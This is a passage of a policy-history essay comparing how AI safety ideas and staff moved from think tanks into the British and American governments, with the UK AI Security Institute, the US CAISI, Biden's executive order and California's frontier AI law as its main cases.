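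CLTR's founders moved the other way, from government to a think tank. Angus Mercer had been a policy adviser and speechwriter in a cabinet minister's office, according to CSER, and before that a senior manager at a public affairs consultancy with clients such as the Gates Foundation. Sophie Dannreuther had worked in the Cabinet Office, and CLTR says she was affiliated with CSER while she ran CLTR. They knew how to write for ministers and had colleagues in Cambridge who knew the research.

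Whittlestone helped write the AI chapter of *Future Proof* in June 2021 and CSER's submission to the Cabinet Office that September. In December she became CLTR's head of AI policy, one of its first two hires beyond the founders, according to Longterm Wiki's *CLTR announces first two hires beyond the founding team*. Six months later she was first author of the post on the defence strategy. Jade Leung, who also contributed to the AI chapter, became AISI's chief technology officer and, in September 2026, its vice-chair.

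Some of this movement is deliberate. The EA Forum lists "facilitating expert placements into government" among CLTR's activities, and *Future Proof* had proposed a fellowship scheme for the same purpose. In its strategy, the UK Ministry of Defence also planned secondments from the technology industry and promised outside experts more opportunities to support policymaking. Mariarosaria Taddeo, a member of its ethics panel, was an Oxford academic who also held a fellowship at the Turing linked to Dstl, the ministry's laboratory.

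### How an idea travels without a citation

Suppose a researcher at a think tank writes a report recommending that water companies test the manual override on their AI systems every six months. A year later she takes a job in the department that regulates water. When a colleague asks her for a paragraph on AI safety, she suggests the same test, because she has already worked out the reasons for it and still believes them. Her manager shortens the paragraph, a lawyer rewrites it, and the minister announces it as the department's policy.

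A search of the policy for the think tank's name would find nothing, even though nobody has concealed anything. The researcher may not even remember where she first made the argument. A test that relies on citations would miss this influence, so CLTR's rare appearance in official documents is not a good reason to dismiss it.

A staff move alone does not prove influence. A department may have hired a researcher because it had already decided on stricter tests, and left her only to work out the details. She may also have changed her mind, or lost the argument to a colleague. In Leung's case, the government had decided to test advanced models before it needed a chief technology officer to organise the tests. To find out what a newcomer changed, a historian would need drafts from before and after she arrived, or an account from colleagues of what they had planned to do.

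### When several voices may be one

A minister will tend to believe a warning more if she hears it from a think tank, a university centre and a training institute than from just one of them. But three opinions are better evidence than one only if people reached them separately. If the same donor funds all three organisations, they may agree because of whom the donor chose to support. The donor doesn't have to give instructions, because a foundation that worries about AI will naturally fund people who share the worry.

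Shared authors are easier to document here than shared funders. Besides the post on the defence strategy, a paper on national resilience on the website of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk commends *Future Proof* for its "costed, actionable recommendations". Two of the paper's three signatories, Ord and Mercer, had written *Future Proof*, so an official who took the paper as Cambridge's endorsement would have mistaken their praise of their own report for independent support.

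The problem extends beyond people who worry about extreme risks. RUSI and CETaS both had GCHQ as a client and shared several researchers, so their agreement that the agencies should adopt AI is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent institutes would be.

The organisations can fairly reply that they disclose most of this. RUSI named GCHQ in the first line of its summary, CETaS named the Turing programme, Open Philanthropy put its grant online, and the post on the defence strategy lists every author's employer. Their clients also differ. GCHQ has no obvious interest in pleasing an American foundation, so if researchers who work for both reach similar conclusions, the funding is a less likely explanation. Anyone who doubts the reports can check their arguments, which are not wrong just because the authors know one another.

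Disclosure works well for readers who have time to check it, but less well in a department with hundreds of consultation responses, where an official may simply count how many organisations support each proposal. It does nothing for private briefings, which make up much of CLTR's work and some of RUSI's. The reply is therefore a good defence of the individual published reports, but a poor defence of the impression that several of them make together. Departments could easily reduce the problem by asking everyone who responds to a consultation to list their main funders and any other responses they helped write.

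## Whether London took up safety ideas more directly than Washington

The evidence only partly supports the view that safety ideas reached British ministers more directly than American officials. One might expect a more direct route in Britain because so few people advised Whitehall on extreme AI risks that the same names appear on reports from London, Oxford and Cambridge, while Washington has more think tanks, more donors and a much larger government. Britain did build the better-funded and steadier testing institute, but the United States was first to put a legal duty on frontier developers, and some American states have frontier AI laws while Britain has none.

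### The hypothesis

The argument for London rests on three claims:

1. Britain has fewer intermediaries than the United States.
2. Where there are fewer intermediaries, an idea passes through fewer of them on its way to a decision.
3. An idea that passes through fewer of them arrives sooner and changes less.

The small number of British think tanks can explain what Britain did only if all three are true. The first is the easiest to check but the least informative on its own, because a city can have dozens of think tanks that never work with one another's ideas.

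### The number of intermediaries

A fair count needs the same rule for both capitals. Suppose an organisation qualifies if it is independent of government and AI companies, has an office in or near the capital, and has published policy research on AI safety or security. Each organisation counts once, in the country where it has its headquarters.

At least eight organisations qualify in London: RUSI, CETaS, CLTR, the Tony Blair Institute, Chatham House, IISS, the Ada Lovelace Institute and ControlAI. At least sixteen qualify in Washington: RAND, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Brookings Institution, the Carnegie Endowment, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the Center for a New American Security, the Atlantic Council, the Federation of American Scientists, the Institute for Progress, the Special Competitive Studies Project, Americans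 for Responsible Innovation, the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Bipartisan Policy Center, the R Street Institute, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation and the Foundation for American Innovation.

Both figures are minimums, since small groups are easy to miss, but a longer search would probably widen the gap. Adding university towns would not close it, because Britain would gain GovAI and CSER while the United States would gain centres at Stanford, Berkeley and Harvard. Britain therefore has fewer intermediaries, but not fewer for its size, since the United States has about five times as many people and a far larger government to advise.

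The count is a poor measure of how many organisations handle any one idea. An engineer who thinks governments should test AI agents before water companies use them might take the idea to CLTR in London. In Washington she could choose from sixteen organisations, but she would need only one. Having more think tanks adds a step only if one passes the idea to another, or if officials wait for several to agree. That waiting could cause a real delay, since an official who hears sixteen opinions may take longer to settle on one.

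The best-documented American route into government was very short. RAND is a non-profit research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, including the armed forces. In December 2023 Politico reported, partly from a recording of an internal meeting, that RAND had helped to draft President Biden's executive order on AI and had promoted its reporting requirement for developers. If that is right, RAND was the only link between the specialists and the president's text, and some of the specialists worked at RAND themselves, so they needed no intermediary.

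People also carried ideas into the American government by changing jobs. Jason Matheny, the founding director of CSET, joined the White House in 2021 and took over RAND the following year. Ben Buchanan, who had also worked at CSET, was advising the White House on AI when Biden signed the order. The Horizon Institute for Public Service places technology specialists in Congress and federal agencies as fellows. Open Philanthropy, which made CLTR's largest known grant, also funded RAND, CSET and Horizon. The people in Washington who worked on extreme AI risks thus formed a fairly small network, much like their counterparts in London.

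### The decisions of autumn 2023

Biden signed his executive order on 30 October 2023. On 1 November his administration announced a US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. Britain launched AISI the next day. These decisions are unusually easy to compare because they came so close together.

Measuring speed and fidelity also requires a common starting point, and a convenient one is the open letter that the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published in March 2023. The letter called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. It also asked governments for new regulators, tracking of highly capable systems and large stocks of computing power, certification, liability rules and public money for safety research. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025),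 a history of British AI regulation from GovAI, lists Ian Hogarth, later AISI's chair, among the signatories. Many of the letter's ideas were older, so it shows how quickly each government responded to the same public demand, but not where the ideas began.

| | British taskforce and AISI | American reporting duty | American institute at NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediaries on the best-documented route | None | One, RAND | Unknown |
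| Time from the open letter | 1 month to the taskforce, 7 to AISI | 7 months | 7 months |
| Fidelity to the letter | Public money for safety research; no regulator, certification or liability | Tracking of the largest training runs; no pause or liability | Government testing and guidance; no regulator or certification |
| Money | £100 million at the start | No separate fund | About $10 million a year |
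| Legal force | None; companies give access voluntarily | Binding on developers | None; companies make voluntary agreements |
| Survival | Still running after a change of party and two changes of prime minister | Revoked after less than 15 months | Still running, with two new names and a weaker position |

Britain was less far ahead of the United States than it appears, because the taskforce did not make safety research its priority until June and the two countries' institutes opened a day apart. The two governments also adopted different recommendations from the letter. Britain funded research and the United States began to track large training runs, but neither asked companies to pause.

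The claim that Britain had no intermediary is also less certain than the American figure. It relies on what Sunak, Clifford and other participants have said about themselves, and they had little reason to credit a think tank. RAND's part in the executive order became public because someone leaked a recording. A similar leak in London might reveal an intermediary there too.

The American decision had much more legal force. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the order required developers of systems more advanced than any that then existed to report their training runs and safety tests to the government. It set the threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations and relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct private industry for national defence. Britain did not require such reports at the time and still does not.

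But Biden had issued the order without Congress, so his successor could undo it the same way. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making companies report every quarter. It had not finished that rule when Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Republicans had promised the repeal in their platform.

Direct access to ministers has not always brought quick results in Britain either. In April 2018 a House of Lords committee, which could address ministers directly, proposed a global summit in London on the ethical use of AI, to be held by the end of 2019. As Ritchie and colleagues recount, Britain held a summit more than five years later, in November 2023, and by then its main subject was the danger from frontier models. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested an international summit to Sunak themselves, and he announced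 one within weeks. The committee's access was no less direct than theirs, but the government it addressed had other priorities.

### The two institutes since 2023

The institutes were nearly alike at first but have since developed very differently. The Trump administration renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

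CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That year's congressional funding deal gave NIST $55 million for AI research, of which up to $10 million could go to CAISI, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal*.

Published comparisons of the British and American institutes' budgets vary slightly. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts the American budget at about one-eighth of AISI's. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from the AI news site Transformer, gives AISI almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. It counts $15 million for the American side because it includes half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. Either way, AISI's budget is between $80 million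 and $90 million a year. Britain's economy is roughly an eighth the size of America's, so Britain spends about fifty to sixty times as much on its institute relative to national income.

The gap is about to widen, because in October 2026 the British government promised AISI an additional £120 million for testing new systems and developing technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Treasury did not say how many years the money would cover. If it covers three, as a smaller grant to a different institute does, it would raise AISI's annual budget by more than half. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* notes that the pledge followed security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models during testing. The pledge is therefore better evidence that the government was alarmed than that a think tank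 persuaded it.

AISI also seems to have more influence at home than the American institute does. In July 2026 Transformer reported that the American institute played only a minor part in the decisions to put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Its staff apparently tested the model days before it went offline, and its head, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the model's technical capabilities. But the outcome depended more on a contest between the treasury secretary, the White House chief of staff, the president's former AI adviser and several business leaders. Anthropic's safety document for those models lists several weaknesses that AISI found and none that the American institute found, as does OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6.

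Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which also funds CLTR, so the publication may be inclined to favour a stronger institute. The companies' own documents are better evidence, though they include only the findings the companies chose to publish.

Politics has weakened the American institute further. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In June the administration stopped the institute from publishing its assessments of models. Fall, who replaced Burns, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now also acts as the institute's director.

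In October the administration planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. By November some staff were already reporting informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press. A White House official defended the closer relationship by citing problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

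Moving the officials removes a department from the path between their tests and the president's staff. Supporters say this could give the findings more prominence, but critics told the Associated Press that the White House might instead alter or mute findings that the technology industry disliked. A shorter route may not make advice more faithful, because a department can protect the people who write a warning even if it sometimes delays it.

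AISI has moved closer to the prime minister without drawing the same complaint. Leung, its chief technology officer, also served as the prime minister's AI adviser. But this access did not make Andy Burnham take an early interest in AI. When he entered office in July 2026, AI seemed "largely peripheral" to him, according to a Financial Times article quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. He already had the same institute and several of the same advisers four months before he made AI the main subject of Britain's G20 presidency. The changes in November were the cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions and the letter he received from AISI.

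### Laws on frontier developers

Britain looks much less direct on binding rules. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its legislative plans, the new Labour government repeated its manifesto promise of such rules for the most powerful AI companies, but no frontier AI bill followed. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that ministers feared losing overseas investment, especially from American companies that could easily go elsewhere.

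When the Conservative government said in February 2024 that binding requirements might eventually become necessary, CLTR warned that delay had drawbacks too, including uncertainty for businesses. Conservative and Labour ministers nevertheless kept to voluntary arrangements. Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was still struggling in October 2026 to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

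The nearest thing to a frontier AI law is the new clause in the cyber security bill, which MPs debated in late November. Miller reports in *Cyber security* that it would let the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. The concern with loss of control has now reached the text of a bill. But the minister could not immediately give MPs an example of an incident the clause would cover, and reporting near misses would still be voluntary for companies. Miller's firm sells products that monitor AI agents, so it would benefit from stricter rules.

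California acted sooner. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator, introduced a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to build in a way to shut them down fully. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and asked a group of experts, whose leaders included the president of the Carnegie Endowment, to propose something better. In September 2025 Newsom signed a milder bill by Wiener, which took effect in January 2026.

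Under California's law, the largest frontier developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days. They face fines of up to $1 million for each violation. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. New York's own law on frontier developers, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

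California's proposal took 19 months to go through a legislature, a veto, an expert group and a second bill, and it lost its shutdown requirement on the way. It did badly on both the number of hands it passed through and fidelity to the original idea, but it became a law that companies must obey. Four days before Newsom signed it, CLTR asked Britain to make AI companies report incidents, and Britain has not yet done so.

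Congress has not matched the states. Some members have wanted to replace state AI laws with a single federal one, but most Democrats did not support a draft bill because it included a provision to do so. That may change after the Democrats won both houses in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state laws weaker than its own rules. Her version would also expand incident reporting and require audits when companies use AI to develop new models.

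### Other explanations for the difference

A British prime minister normally commands a majority in the Commons, while an American president must bargain with Congress over laws and money. This difference explains the institutes' budgets well. In July 2026 the president's science adviser said that the American institute needed more resources. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill to give the institute a permanent legal basis, thought it would need about $100 million a year, and the leading Democrat on his committee said she would have supported that amount. The bill provides only $20 million, FedScoop reports. Transformer attributes this to a House rule that bars committees from exceeding a spending ceiling. In Britain the chancellor could announce £120 million a few days before his Budget.

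The government's control of Parliament does not explain Britain's record on AI legislation well. Labour had a large majority from July 2024 and a manifesto promise to regulate frontier developers, so it could have passed an act if it had wanted to. The same control also puts AISI at risk, because no statute guarantees its existence. A prime minister who disliked AISI's work could close it or break it up almost as easily as Trump revoked Biden's order.

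Sunak's personal interest is a strong explanation for the founding of AISI. He became prime minister a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, knew Silicon Valley well and wanted technology to revive a weak economy. Ritchie and colleagues describe how, in March 2023, his government published a white paper that called rules on foundation models premature, then moved to a safety taskforce and a global summit within about three months. No new think tank appeared in London in those months, so the warnings from company heads and the public reaction to ChatGPT are more likely causes of the shift.

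Leaders' views could also explain the American record. Biden wanted reports from developers and Trump did not. In September 2026, according to the Associated Press, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. That month he also asked the leading companies to police themselves under a voluntary pact. Advisers may have helped form a leader's views, in which case a think tank could have had influence earlier. But Sunak's interest cannot explain why AISI continued after he left office.

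AISI's survival had more to do with the opposition's stance. The party in power changed in both countries after 2023. Labour had attacked Sunak for doing too little, and Peter Kyle, who later became technology secretary, had called for binding requirements on companies, so the new government had no reason to close AISI. Trump, by contrast, had campaigned against Biden's order. Intermediaries may have contributed, since CLTR briefed Labour before the election, but Kyle had taken his position months earlier.

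The presence of AI companies in London helped in a more limited way. DeepMind started there in 2010 and stayed after Google bought it in 2014, so ministers had the head of a leading laboratory nearby. AISI could also hire researchers in London. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said he would once have expected a government testing body to go badly wrong, but that AISI began large-scale tests as soon as it had access to a model. He was praising tests that his own company had agreed to.

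Having AI laboratories nearby cannot fully explain why London took up safety ideas more directly than Washington, because most of the leading companies are American. California, where several of them are based, did pass a law after its governor vetoed an earlier bill. Companies based in a country can inform its government, but they can also lobby it and threaten to leave. Britain has few leading companies of its own, but it still worried about driving away foreign ones.

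### How more intermediaries can help

Under the hypothesis, every additional organisation is a delay, but there is a good case that having more of them improves policy, even when they slow a particular idea down.

Organisations with different funders and politics can find one another's mistakes. In London, several apparently separate endorsements of CLTR's ideas came from people who had worked on the original report, and a minister would have gained more from one well-informed opponent. The Washington list includes bodies that favour light regulation, such as the R Street Institute, and others that want strict rules. When the White House moved closer to the American institute, staff at the Federation of American Scientists, the Brennan Center for Justice and Upturn, a civil rights group, criticised aspects of the government's approach in one Associated Press article. They did not reverse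 the decision, but the public heard their objections while the decision was still taking effect.

A larger field can also support more specialised work. RAND had enough staff and money to run an experiment that a think tank with 11 staff could hardly have run. Teams planned a biological attack, some with the help of language models and some with only the internet. In January 2024 RAND reported no significant difference between the plans. The result was inconvenient for RAND, which had urged the government to track such models, and the systems it tested are now old.

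The United States has several routes into law, so advocates who failed at the White House could try Congress, and then a state capital. Trump could cancel the federal reporting duty in a day but could not repeal a California statute. In November 2026 a cross-party group in the House formed an AI safety caucus with more than two dozen members, and a business group, the Leadership Now Project, called for mandatory incident reporting and a power to halt dangerous deployments, as Lau and colleagues report. CLTR had proposed similar versions of both measures in Britain 14 months earlier.

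A safety proposal can have a better overall chance in a system with more places to take it, even if each place is less likely to adopt it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a proposal has a 30 per cent chance of success in a given year if it can go only to a British minister. In the United States it might have only a 10 per cent chance in each of five places: the White House, Congress and three state legislatures. If those chances were independent, the proposal would have a 41 per cent chance of succeeding in at least one. In reality the chances are linked, because the same accident or lobbying campaign can affect all five. The success might also cover only one state.

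Defenders of the British arrangement can answer that many of these routes lead to weak or conflicting rules, and that companies, unlike small organisations, have the money to fight in all of them. An American proposal may also spend years in committees while models improve every few months. This answer is persuasive for an urgent task such as setting up a testing team, where a government can correct its mistakes later. It is less persuasive for a law with heavy penalties, where objections from several sources are more likely to expose a bad clause before a court has to interpret it.

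### What two countries can prove

More intermediaries do not always make a government slower. The United States had more of them than Britain, but it issued its order three days before Britain launched AISI. A short route also does not guarantee prompt uptake, since Britain had one and still waited five years for its summit.

Comparing two countries cannot show why Britain's institute did better. They differ in their constitutions, leaders, parties, companies and size as well as in their number of think tanks, and any of these could explain the result. Which country comes out ahead also depends on the decision being compared, since London leads on testing institutes but American governments lead on legal duties.

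The two governments also did not act independently. Sunak announced his plan for an AI safety institute on 26 October 2023, and the United States announced its own six days later, during his summit. The Biden administration may have copied the idea, or moved up its own announcement to avoid appearing behind. The institutes later agreed to share research and testing. People in both capitals read the same papers and applied to some of the same donors for funding.

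Changes within one country are more informative, because much else stays the same. Washington had about as many think tanks in October 2023, when the federal government demanded safety reports, as in January 2025, when it cancelled the demand. The change of president can explain that reversal, but the number of think tanks cannot. In London, the think tanks were much the same in July and November 2026, but the prime minister's view of AI changed completely.

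A better test would compare more governments. Japan, Canada, Singapore and others set up AI safety institutes after the summit, and American states have considered many similar bills on frontier AI. Researchers could apply one counting rule in each place, choose a proposal that reached all of them in roughly the same form, and record when each government acted and how much of the proposal it kept. They would also have to include the governments that did nothing, since a list of successes alone would make almost any route look effective.
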